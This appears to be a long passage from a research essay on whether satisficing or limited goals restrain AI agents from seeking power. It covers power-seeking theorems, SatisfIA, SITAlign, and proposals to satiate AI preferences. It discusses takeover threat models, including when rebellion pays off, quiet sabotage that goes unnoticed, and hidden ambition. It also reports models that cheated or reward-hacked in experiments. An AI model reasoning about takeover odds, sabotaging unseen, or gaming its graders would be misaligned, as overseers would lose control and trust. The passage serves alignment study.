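That makes it important to choose limits that outsiders can check. An inspector can't easily tell from an agent's behaviour whether its goal is capped, but can much more easily confirm that a separate program blocks payments above a fixed sum and that a person approved each increase. A standard for such controls would reward companies for restraint that customers can verify. The audiences in El and Zou's experiment had no way to verify restraint.

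## Arguments from people and firms in AI alignment

Enforceable limits would matter less if capable agents tended to restrain themselves. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, think this is possible because people and corporations mostly restrain themselves.

1. People and corporations are capable and pursue goals.
2. More power would help most of them reach those goals, yet very few try to take control of everything.
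3. So a capable agent with goals does not necessarily try to take control.
4. Capable AI agents will resemble people and corporations in whatever restrains them.
5. So capable AI agents will probably not try to take control either.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Step 4 is the weak point, because it depends on what causes the restraint, and the argument's supporters give different causes.

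### A takeover that is not worth the trouble

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people refrain from seeking vast power mainly because it would take too many resources and too much effort. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) She would like a good romance, and controlling the universe might help her find one, but it would be so difficult that she never considers it. She thinks the same is true of almost any human goal. Whether it would also be true of an AI's goals depends, in her view, on quantities that nobody has estimated.

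A simple model shows which quantities matter. Suppose that ordinary means give an agent a fraction v of what total control would give it, that an attempt to take control succeeds with probability p, and that failure leaves the agent with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if

p > v

Suppose a failed attempt to take over the world would leave an agent with nothing it values. A person whose life is already 90 percent as good as it would be if they ruled the world would then need a better than 90 percent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. An agent that maximizes paperclips, and can make only a millionth of what the whole planet's resources would allow, would need a chance of just over one in a million.

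A capped goal does much to discourage a takeover. If the shop agent has a 99 percent chance of earning its $2,000 honestly, it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99 percent sure of success. In this model, the cap does less to discourage small steps. An agent that would never attempt a takeover may still apply for extra credit, because it loses almost nothing if the bank refuses.

A maximizer with poor odds of taking over would also leave the world alone, so this kind of restraint isn't satisficing. It also weakens as the odds improve. Grace accepts that an AI would probably find a takeover easier than she would, but doubts it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals.

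She also doubts that AI agents will be maximizers. Her "pseudo-agents" push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. One example is a house-cleaning system built from a huge number of if-then rules, which would not tend to look for strange new ways to tidy a house. Grace expects some demand for such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

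*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that this depends on how hard the job is. An AI can drive a car across town using known methods, but to prevent all diseases it would have to find new ones, many of which would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes jobs harder, because once one party uses a powerful AI to win elections, its opponents need one that can beat it. In the model above, ordinary means achieve little towards such goals, so v is low and a takeover needs less favourable odds.

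Grace and her critics also disagree about deadlines. She points out that someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend the game gathering resources. Jenner and Treutlein answer that an AI able to take over the world within a year might do so even for a goal that extends only a few years ahead.

### Other values, and where they come from

The philosopher David Thorstad attributes human restraint to people's values. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He also says that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. If he is right, people may hold back even when they are likely to succeed, which they would not do if only the consequences of failure deterred them.

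In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many goals, the second is that many agents will pursue power, and the third is that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The bank example shows that the second claim does not follow from the first. The third also needs its own argument, because people can seek a pay rise without seeking control of the world.

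To show that AI systems may have competing values too, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it recognizes the moral problem but weak evidence about what it would do, since most of the students who lied about their scores in the word game would probably also have said that lying is wrong.

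In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued more cautiously that since human values exist, something in the way a human brain learns must produce them. If researchers found out how people come to care about dogs, or about each other, developers might be able to produce similar values in an AI. Pope and Turner thought studying people was a better starting point than inventing designs for imaginary minds, but they did not claim that AI systems will behave well because people do.

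One critic replied that people behave well towards each other partly because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat animals, which are much weaker, far worse. Defenders pointed to loving parents and vegans to show that people can care about the weak. They also noted that aircraft can lift a ton and birds cannot, yet both use the same aerodynamic principles. These examples justify the research, but they do not predict how an agent will behave if its training differs from a human childhood.

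None of these authors bases the case on research into satisficing. Grace and Thorstad mostly appeal to common knowledge about people, and Pope and Turner are interested in how brains form values. In the research, people and firms often raise their targets after success and take risks or cheat when they fall short, which is less reassuring than everyday experience.

### Bostrom on goals with a limit

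The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed satisficing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI has to make a million paperclips and no more. It can never be certain that it has made them, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. It can therefore keep using resources to make success more certain, like the shop agent that takes another line of credit.

Bostrom also considered an AI that accepts any plan with, say, a 95 percent chance of success. Such an AI has no need to keep improving its odds, but nothing guarantees that the plan it picks will be modest. Armstrong's satisficer, for example, may turn itself into a maximizer. A person who needs paperclips thinks of buying wire long before thinking of taking over a steelworks. Human satisficing is fairly safe partly because people tend to think of modest plans first, and an AI may think of its options in a different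 order.

### A theorem about decision rules

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, who works on non-maximizing AI agents, wrote in the discussion under *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that he had not yet seen a formal argument that such agents would seek power as readily as maximizers. The closest to one is a theorem in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

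Their main illustration is the video game Pac-Man. The player can turn left and die at once, or turn right and survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values one of these three outcomes at 10 points, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign these values. An agent that takes the best outcome dies in the two where death is worth 10 points and survives in the other four.

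Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least a threshold, which is 3 points here. If death is worth 0, the agent always survives. If death is worth at least 3, it is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the agent dies half the time. The last row of the table adds a rule closer to Simon's, in which the agent considers outcomes in order, starting with death, and takes the first acceptable one.

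| Decision rule | Orders in which survival is more likely | Equally likely | Orders in which death is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Consider death first, take the first outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The theorem covers the first three rules because they are "retargetable". Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) and B the larger one (cherry and apple). A rule is retargetable n times if, for every assignment of values that makes it favour A, there are n ways of swapping the values that make it favour B, and all the swapped assignments are different. It follows that

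number of assignments favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

The proof works by counting. Each assignment of values that favours A is matched with n assignments that favour B, and no two A-favouring assignments share a match. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because death can swap values with either the cherry or the apple.

In this theorem, seeking power means keeping more outcomes within reach, as Pac-Man does by staying alive. If gaining resources opened up a thousand comparable outcomes for each one available without them, at least a thousand times as many assignments would favour gaining them as would favour doing without. The result does not depend on the agent maximizing value, and it holds even for an agent that always picks the outcome it values least.

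The theorem gives every reassignment of values equal weight, but developers do not choose goals at random. An owner who gives the shop agent a $2,000 target has picked one particular goal, and the theorem does not give the probability that an agent with that goal will seek power. The theorem is more relevant to mistakes, where a developer has little control over which goal the agent ends up with, because there are more ways for the agent to get a goal that favours gaining power than one that does not.

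The theorem also excludes rules that depend on the order of search. Turner and Tadepalli cite Simon's 1956 article for satisficing, but their satisficer sees all the acceptable outcomes at once instead of searching for one. The last row of the table shows that the tendency can reverse when the agent searches in a fixed order. An agent that reliably considers modest plans first could therefore avoid this tendency, while one that considers ambitious plans first might seek power even more often than the theorem suggests.

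Finally, the agent has to be able to reach the outcomes it chooses among. Pressing random buttons usually gets Pac-Man killed, but steering towards a randomly chosen final outcome usually requires him to survive. In the harder game Montezuma's Revenge, the older learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given. Go-Explore, a newer algorithm, can find its way through the level. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, which would make the theorem more relevant as agents become more skilled.

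Turner and his colleagues state that their theorem does not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Thorstad argues that such theorems, including an earlier one by Turner and other colleagues, do not show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. For example, surviving in Pac-Man does not require taking anything from anyone.

### What holds people and firms back

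Grace also applies the argument for AI risk to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do far more than any individual. The argument then seems to imply that corporations will destroy humanity, yet people generally regard the problems corporations cause as manageable. A critic might answer that corporations consist of people, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough to be that dangerous. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include those conditions.

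Jenner and Treutlein name conditions that leave a corporation with no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. It contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and they are hard to coordinate. Another reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that corporations are the wrong comparison, because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments also have a less reassuring record. In the twentieth century, some killed millions of their own citizens, and several built nuclear arsenals.

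Firms and governments depend on people who can refuse orders. Suppose an illegal scheme needs twenty employees, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Twenty copies of the same AI model with the same instructions may all make the same decision, which would raise that chance to nearly 90 percent. Real employees influence each other, and companies do commit crimes, but a company that replaces its staff with copies of one model may lose an important safeguard.

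Differences between people protect society in a similar way. If 1 person in 100 is ruthless, the other 99 can usually contain that person. Copies of an AI model lack this variety, so if a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of being ruthless, there is a 1 in 100 chance that every copy is ruthless.

People also die, which ends their plans unless someone else continues them. Corporations can last for centuries, so mortality can't explain their restraint, but they need people to act for them. An AI system might have neither limit, since it can run for as long as someone supplies computing power and may be able to act without human staff.

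Law and other people's opinions restrain both people and firms. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions around people do not yet constrain AI systems. Some institutions could constrain them. Grace notes that an AI that owns no property and receives no wages will gather power slowly, because its earnings go to its owner. That protection lasts only as long as owners and governments maintain it, and the shop agent already has access to a payment account.

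### People who did have the chance

Most people have never had a realistic chance of taking over a country, let alone the world. In the earlier model, their p is close to zero, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with better odds. Rulers and monopolists have had better odds, so their behavior is stronger evidence.

Some people and firms keep expanding their power or wealth instead of stopping once they have enough. Napoleon took power as First Consul in 1799, became consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804, and invaded Russia in 1812. Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining by around 1880, and its dominance ended after the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Francisco Pizarro started the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, who had steel weapons and horses.

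George Washington, by contrast, gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797, when he could probably have won another term. Rulers are also unusual, because people with little ambition rarely reach such positions. Their behavior may therefore overstate how badly an average person would use great power, just as the behavior of ordinary citizens makes people seem more restrained than they are. Agents trained and selected to win contests would resemble the rulers more than the citizens.

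Great power could also turn harmless differences in values into serious conflicts. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, describes an argument that people who agree on what is good in today's world might, if they had much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The group also notes the counterargument that human values may be similar after long reflection. Heitzig concludes that replacing maximizers is not sufficient for safety, because even people who do not optimize can do great harm if they are powerful and have the wrong goals. He therefore thinks nobody, human or AI, should be able to acquire too much power.

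### Wanting approval

Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who studies how the brain works and what that implies for AI safety. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), he attributes much of human restraint to what he calls Approval Reward, an innate social drive that makes people feel good when others approve of them, or when they imagine that others would.

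Byrnes uses this drive to explain why people find kindness and deference natural, and why they see someone who pursues a goal by unorthodox means as unusual and suspicious. The drive also helps explain why social norms are mostly stable. People who have it tend to find warnings about ruthless AI bizarre, because they rarely meet anyone who behaves that way. An AI without the drive might have no inhibition against acting ruthlessly.

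This account differs from both Grace's and Thorstad's. Someone who wants approval may refuse power even when it is easy to get, but developers would have to reproduce that drive in an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an AI that learns much as a human brain does and pursues its reward with complete indifference to human welfare. He asks what reward function could give such an AI something like human social drives, but has no settled answer. In a comment on his December post, he wrote that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work on a highly capable AI, although he could not prove it.

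Approval also has drawbacks as a safeguard. Whether it restrains a person depends on whose approval they want, and many of Napoleon's supporters approved of his conquests. An AI rewarded for approval might learn to hide what people would disapprove of, much as El and Zou's models learned to win over audiences that could not check the facts.

### What language models may inherit

The best answer to Byrnes's worry is that language models learn from human writing, in which people keep promises, respect property and decide that they have enough. A model may therefore acquire something like human moderation without having a human brain. The emotion vectors that Anthropic traced largely to pretraining show that patterns learned from human writing can affect what a model does as well as what it says.

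*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that inherited values need not be perfect. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will have alien drives that become catastrophic once the systems are powerful enough. The paper replies that developers do not need to build an AI whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the extreme. This point matters most for AI systems of intermediate ability, which could then help with safety research on stronger ones.

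Grace makes a related argument that a model trained on many examples of human values might get them nearly right. Leaving out the nose would ruin a picture of a face, but image generators almost never do this because they have learned from a great many faces. Jenner and Treutlein reply that producing a typical face is different from searching for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, which does not look like a face at all. Pretraining resembles producing a typical face, but reinforcement learning can resemble the search.

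How much inherited moderation survives reinforcement learning depends on how heavy the training is and what it rewards. Suppose that after pretraining a model uses plan C from the paperclip example, which secures extra resources first, in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and otherwise uses plan A. If the developer applies a KL penalty with weight β, the policy that scores best multiplies the original odds of plan C against plan A by

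e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is plan C's average score minus plan A's. A smaller β means that the model can move further from what it inherited. Without deductions, Δ is 0.999 − 0.90 = 0.099. With the earlier deduction of 0.12 for gathering extra resources, it is −0.021.

| Weight β of the KL penalty | Share of attempts using plan C, no deduction | Share of attempts using plan C, with deduction |
|---|---|---|
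| 1 | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.01% |

The model largely keeps its inherited habit when the penalty is heavy. When the penalty is light, the model's choice depends mainly on the score, and a modest difference in reliability is enough to make a rare plan the usual one. The same light penalty makes plan C even rarer if it scores lower than the other plans. Heavy reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily destroy moderation, but the developer can no longer rely on human text to supply it.

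The calculation assumes that plan C is possible during training. If it isn't, the model may learn a general ruthlessness that shows up elsewhere. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes raised this possibility for OpenAI's model o3. Users had reported that o3 lied and cheated, and he suggested that its training might have pushed it towards ruthless pursuit of goals even if cheating had never earned it a reward. He offered this as one possible explanation, without evidence for it.

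In the investment fund experiments, newer models kept to their assigned goals better than their predecessors did, even though they had probably undergone more reinforcement learning. This is modest grounds for hope, but keeping to an assigned goal is different from declining extra resources that would help achieve it.

Human text also includes Napoleon's letters, business plans that promise to crush competitors, and stories in which desperate people cheat. A model that has learned to imitate both modest and ambitious people may behave like either, depending on the situation and the role its instructions give it.

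A developer could test whether moderation fades during reinforcement learning by saving copies of a model at intervals and giving each one the capped-goal test, in which the shop agent reaches its target with resources to spare. If later copies used more of the surplus to expand, given the same instructions and opportunities, that would be direct evidence that training was weakening the inherited restraint.

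## AI designs that borrow aspiration levels

Developers who doubt that an AI's inherited moderation will survive training can try to design restraint into it. The SatisfIA project gives an agent an exact target instead of something to maximize. SITAlign sets minimum standards for a language model's answers. A 2026 proposal would have developers satisfy those of an AI system's preferences that take few resources to satisfy, so that it has less reason to misbehave. Of the three, only SatisfIA removes maximization from the agent's main decision rule.

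### An agent that aims at its target exactly

Heitzig and his colleagues have worked on SatisfIA since 2023. They doubt that anyone can write down a goal that would be safe to maximize, so they give their agent a measure, such as the number of apples in a kitchen, and a value that the total should have on average. A higher total does not count as better.

Suppose that two actions have expected results of 4 and 10, and that the target is 6. The agent takes the action worth 10 with probability

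p = (6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 1/3

and the action worth 4 with probability 2/3, which makes the average exactly 6. Simon's chooser would simply take the action worth 10, because anything above the target is satisfactory.

The exact target responds to Armstrong's 2011 argument that satisficers may turn themselves into maximizers. An agent that needs an average of exactly 6 would overshoot if it became a maximizer, as would the agent with two bounds in his 2017 paper. Heitzig's team has set aside the related problem of an agent that leads other agents to maximize.

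Most jobs take more than one step, so the agent has to pass its target along as it goes.

1. Before it starts, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that are still achievable from every situation and after every action.
2. It gives each available action a sub-target. This is the current target if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action can achieve.
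3. It picks two candidate actions, one with a sub-target at or below the current target and one at or above it, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average right.
4. Once it sees what happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the new situation's range.

In one of the project's examples, a household robot has a target of 2.5 apples, and the market sells them in packs of three. The robot can buy one pack or two. If it walks, it always gets to the market. If it takes the bus, it has a 2/3 chance of arriving in time and otherwise comes home with nothing.

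| Action | Expected apples still achievable | Sub-target |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's candidates are walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If the bus is a candidate, the robot always takes it, because the bus alone can achieve an average of 2.5. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the range of averages possible by bus, the robot sets a target on reaching the market that is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The bus reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

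Heitzig's team proved that this method always works if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable at the start. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. The probabilities in step 3 make the average match the target across actions, and keeping the relative position in step 4 does the same across chance events.

A correct average is a weak guarantee of safety. The robot that takes the bus comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, never 2.5. This hardly matters for weekly shopping, where the errors even out, but it matters a great deal for a decision that can't be repeated. An agent can also meet the guarantee with a much cruder rule, tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximizing or minimizing throughout. Heitzig's team points out that such an agent, if asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, might randomize between an ice age and runaway heating.

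Their own algorithm avoids such extremes when it can, but it can't always. Suppose the target is 5 apples and the robot takes the bus, which can yield at most 4 on average. The robot's sub-target is then 4, so at the market it has to buy as many apples as possible. Whenever a sub-target is at the top or bottom of an action's range, the agent behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. The team suggests making this less extreme by calculating narrower ranges from more moderate plans.

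The design keeps Simon's aspiration level, which changes with events, but not the reason people have one. In Simon's account, people use a target because working out the best option is too hard. This agent does work out the best and worst possible results for every situation, and deliberately aims between them.

### Several measures, and room for caution

The algorithm leaves open which candidate actions the agent picks. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) uses that freedom to make the agent more cautious, and also extends the method to several measures at once. For example, a shopper might have to bring back ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is then a set of acceptable combinations instead of a single number, and the agent has to keep its expected result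 inside that set.

With two measures, the achievable results form a region on a plane. Its shape can be complicated, so Dima and colleagues approximate it with a triangle whose corners are the results of three fixed plans. At each step, the agent picks one action freely and, for each corner, another action that would pull the expected result towards that corner. It then chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities that make the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the expected result acceptable.

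One of their criteria for the free choice is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. When each action has only one possible outcome, it equals the natural logarithm of the number of courses events could take. If the shop agent has three options a day for ten days, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, courses, and the disordering potential is about 11. If access to a second bank account gave it six options a day, there would be about 60 million courses and the potential would be about 18. An agent that prefers low values would tend to avoid using the account.

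A random choice among acceptable actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, but Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that it still tends to favour whatever keeps more outcomes reachable. Taking disordering potential into account works against this tendency. Dima and colleagues recommend only making high values of it less likely, because minimizing it outright would reintroduce optimization.

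They also discuss a user who asks for "at least" a certain amount. The agent then starts as an ordinary satisficer, but the algorithm often shrinks the acceptable range when passing it along. As a result, the agent may later have an upper limit that nobody gave it, and may avoid maximizing where an ordinary satisficer would not.

The calculations have to cover every situation that could arise. Preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, but a real shop has far more transitions than any program could list.

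### Learning the values, and writing the rule by hand

Heitzig's team first tried to avoid such a list by adapting Q-learning, in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The results were promising in simple games where the agent repeatedly chose between slot machines, but poor in more complex settings.

In the simplest version, a setting λ determined how far between its worst and best action the agent aimed at every step, from 0 for minimizing to 1 for maximizing. However, λ did not predict the overall result. In one small example the average total was 20λ², so a setting of one half produced 5 out of a possible 20, not 10.

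Passing a target along worked better in principle, but an agent that aims for an exact total needs accurate value estimates, whereas an ordinary Q-learner only needs to rank the best action first. Early in training, the agent's estimates of what it could achieve were too low, so it took the maximizing actions to reach its target and overshot. It later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each round.

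A simpler rule subtracted each reward from the remaining target. It was more stable, but it could leave the agent with a target it could not reach. In one example with a target of 10, the first step had a 50% chance of earning 15 and ending the game. The agent averaged 10 in the other half of games, so its overall average was 12.5.

The team then switched to agents that start with a model of the world and plan from it. Dima and colleagues have since reported that learned values look viable for a single measure in preliminary experiments, so the difficulty may not be permanent.

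The project also assumes that programmers must write the decision rule by hand. If the rule emerged from training, nobody could prove that the agent follows it. This assumption excludes today's language model agents, whose decisions come from one large neural network. A developer could still use a language model to predict the results of each action and have a separate, hand-written program choose the action. The guarantee would then be only as good as the predictions, and the language model might carry out the chosen action ambitiously.

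### SITAlign

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) presents SITAlign, a method that works on ordinary language models. Developers want several things from an answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually score each one and maximize a sum with fixed weights. SITAlign instead maximizes one score and requires only that the others stay above a threshold.

The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and intervenes as it writes. At each step it takes ten likely next tokens and estimates, by having a model complete the answer, how the finished text would score on each criterion. It then adjusts the probability of each token z:

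new probability ∝ original probability × exp[(H(z) + λS(z)) / β]

Here H is the expected helpfulness score, S is the expected harmlessness score, and β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. The weight on harmlessness, λ, is unrelated to the setting in SatisfIA. If the answer would meet the harmlessness threshold anyway, λ is zero and harmlessness has no influence. Otherwise λ rises until S meets the threshold.

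For example, suppose that two tokens were equally likely at first and that β is 1.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Probability, helpfulness only | Probability, threshold of −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2 | −16 | 73% | 50% |
| Token B | 1 | −8 | 27% | 50% |

If only helpfulness counted, the average harmlessness would be about −13.8, below the threshold of −12. A λ of 0.125 makes the two tokens equally likely and raises the average to exactly −12. But the threshold applies to the average, so half the time the model still chooses the token that leads to a score of −16.

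Chehade and colleagues based their threshold of −12 on an experiment. They had a small model, Zephyr-7B, write 20 answers to each of a set of prompts about safety, scored the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless. A developer who cannot accept that up to one in ten of these answers is harmful would need a higher threshold or a better scoring model.

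GPT-4 judged how often SITAlign and MOD, a method that adds up weighted scores, each gave answers at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign beat MOD on helpfulness by 22.3 percent when the second criterion was harmlessness, and by about 10 percent when it was humour. SITAlign also did better on summary quality when the second criterion was faithfulness to the original text.

MOD scored higher on harmlessness, the second criterion in these tests, so part of SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness comes from accepting less harmlessness. A stricter test would compare the two methods' helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness. The experiments also used models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

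Chehade and colleagues present SITAlign as the satisficing that Simon described in 1956, but Simon's chooser has a threshold for everything that matters and maximizes nothing. SITAlign still maximizes its main score, limited only by the thresholds and by β. If the shop agent used the same rule to maximize earnings while keeping complaints below 2 percent, it would have just as much reason to open more shops as before. The thresholds also protect only what the developer thought to list.

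Human managers often work this way, pursuing growth while keeping quality or safety above some minimum. That makes the design realistic, but the habit it borrows does not limit ambition. The researchers leave open whether thresholds reduce the harm from optimizing an imperfect score too hard.

### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

SatisfIA and SITAlign both change how a system chooses. In March 2026, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed satisfying some of the system's preferences instead. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from the premise that training will likely give AI systems some preferences their developers did not intend. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score. Developers can easily grant such a wish, and refusing it gives the AI a reason to work against them.

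Mallen compares this to hunger. Evolution made people care about food for its own sake, which is compatible with being a good person. But almost anyone would probably lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to ensure that people can get food honestly.

He also gives the example of a hungry dog, which works hard for treats while its trainer is watching. If the trainer can't see it, or if someone has spilled food nearby, it is less useful than a fed dog. Developers will want AI systems to do research that people can't easily check, much like a dog its trainer can't see.

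To find out how much to give, the developers would offer the AI a choice between two options on a real task.

- It receives a certain payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.
- It has a 99 percent chance of receiving whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, and a 1 percent chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment.

They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. From then on they pay S for every task, unless they catch the AI undermining their control. An AI that wanted only cheap things would then have reason to rebel only if

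chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise

This is the earlier condition p > v, with the payment determining v. If the AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its developers will keep paying, it needs a more than 79 percent chance of success. If it fully trusts them, it needs more than 99 percent.

Mallen's proposal works only if the AI already has a desire that something can satisfy. Developers would have to discover that desire, so they would not be designing a satisficer. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, with donations to charity as payment, the model generally denied having such preferences. He was unsure how much to believe the denials, because one summary of the model's reasoning suggested that it considered such a preference bad.

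Some evidence suggests that training can produce a desire for high scores. OpenAI tested several versions of its model o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught one copy of each version that graders liked a certain coding style and developers disliked it, and taught another copy the reverse. Later versions sided with the graders more often than earlier ones, while their deference to other authorities changed comparatively little. The test does not show whether a guaranteed high score would satisfy such a model.

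### Mallen's own objections

Mallen's readers disagreed most about the objection that a satisfied AI would be lazy. A model that keeps trying after its program has failed the tests ten times may be doing so to get the score. If it already has the score, it may give up, as many agents do anyway. Some commenters on his drafts thought this would almost certainly defeat the proposal, while others saw no reason to expect it. Mallen thinks developers can measure the problem before deployment. He adds that an AI that slacks off when satisfied was probably not pursuing its score single-mindedly enough to be very dangerous.

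Developers could also train the satisfied model to work hard again, but this might cause what Mallen calls "hedonic adaptation", after the way people get used to good fortune. The model might stop finding the payment satisfying or care less about losing it. Suppose that before the extra training, being caught was fifty times as bad for the AI as a successful rebellion was good. To make the AI try hard, the training may have to make it care more about what it can still gain, which would shrink that ratio. As with a person who gets used to a higher salary, a sum that was once enough might no longer be enough, but the cause would be a change in the model's parameters, and the payment need not change.

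A more serious possibility is that the AI also hides an ambition. Mallen notes that feeding people who want to overthrow their government can make it less stable, because they then have more time to organize. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects more generally that a set of desires has no limit as a whole if any one of them has no limit. People want only so much oxygen, for example, but they also want a better world, and there is no point at which the world is good enough.

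How much this matters depends on whether the AI expects anyone to notice what it does. Suppose 90 percent of what an AI could gain comes from its score and 10 percent from power, and a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. If it normally gets half of the possible score, rebellion is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 45 percent. If the developers guarantee it 99 percent of the score, that threshold rises to about 89 percent, so the guarantee deters open rebellion even in this AI. But if nobody would notice quiet sabotage, the AI keeps its guaranteed score either way, and concern for the score no longer weighs against its desire for power. The guarantee might also fail to deter open rebellion by an AI whose desire for power had no upper limit.

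Mallen does not expect the proposal to work on systems vastly more powerful than people. Such a system could be almost certain of success, and what it was offered could not compete with that. A weaker system might wrongly believe it would succeed. He sees satiation as most useful for early systems that mostly want to help but do careless or dishonest work because they want a good score.

### Tests of satiation so far

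Redwood Research's April 2026 follow-up, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, identifies another obstacle. Much reward hacking may be a reflex, such as always ending a program early so that no test can fail, and developers cannot satisfy a reflex by giving the model something it wants. The paper therefore suggests deliberately training a model to want a good score on the current task, in the hope that this one desire will account for most of its cheating. The desire is named after a dam's spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past the dam. When the model goes into use, its developers tell it that its score will be perfect whatever it does.

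*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, published in May 2026, describes a test on the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4, which seeks a score of 1 and stops seeking it once it is sure to get it. They then trained the model on 200 worked examples in which an unsatisfied PRISM-4 decides to cheat. Finally, they told the model it was not satisfied and had it practise on programming problems, each with one faulty test, so that it could earn the reward only by cheating.

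When the researchers told the trained model that it was satisfied, it cheated on about 10 percent of new problems. Without the 200 examples, it cheated on about 100 percent. They also tried inoculation prompting, a rival method that tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it does not learn to cheat in general. The model cheated on about 50 percent of problems when this instruction was general and about 0 percent when it named the exact cheat. The comparison gives the spillway method an unfair advantage, because the models trained with inoculation prompting got no preparatory training.

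The drop to 10 percent may have little to do with satisfaction. Readers who commented on the spillway experiment pointed out that the model had learned to cheat under one set of instructions and then faced another, so the change of wording alone could have caused the drop. They suggested a control in which the new instructions differ from the old ones by only a few words. The researchers' own observations also count against the intended explanation. On simple problems with correct tests, the unsatisfied model still cheated even though an honest solution would have earned the same score, so pursuit of the score alone does not explain the cheating.

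The experiment also could not test for laziness, because every training problem was faulty and the training did not make the model more useful. The evaluation used only ten new problems. So far, the experiment shows that developers can train a model to cheat much less when it reads a message saying it is satisfied, but not that the model has a desire that the message satisfies.

Evidence from simpler software suggests that it matters who controls the supply. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning could relieve their own needs, with a strict cap on the total reward for doing so. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs instead of solving the task, although solving it would have earned more. They did worse than agents without such a reward until the researchers added a modest penalty for resetting a need. BioBlue's language models, by contrast, overshot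 a level they were supposed to hold. Capping reward therefore does not ensure either that an agent stops at the right point or that it does its job first.

### When the target is missed, exceeded or changed

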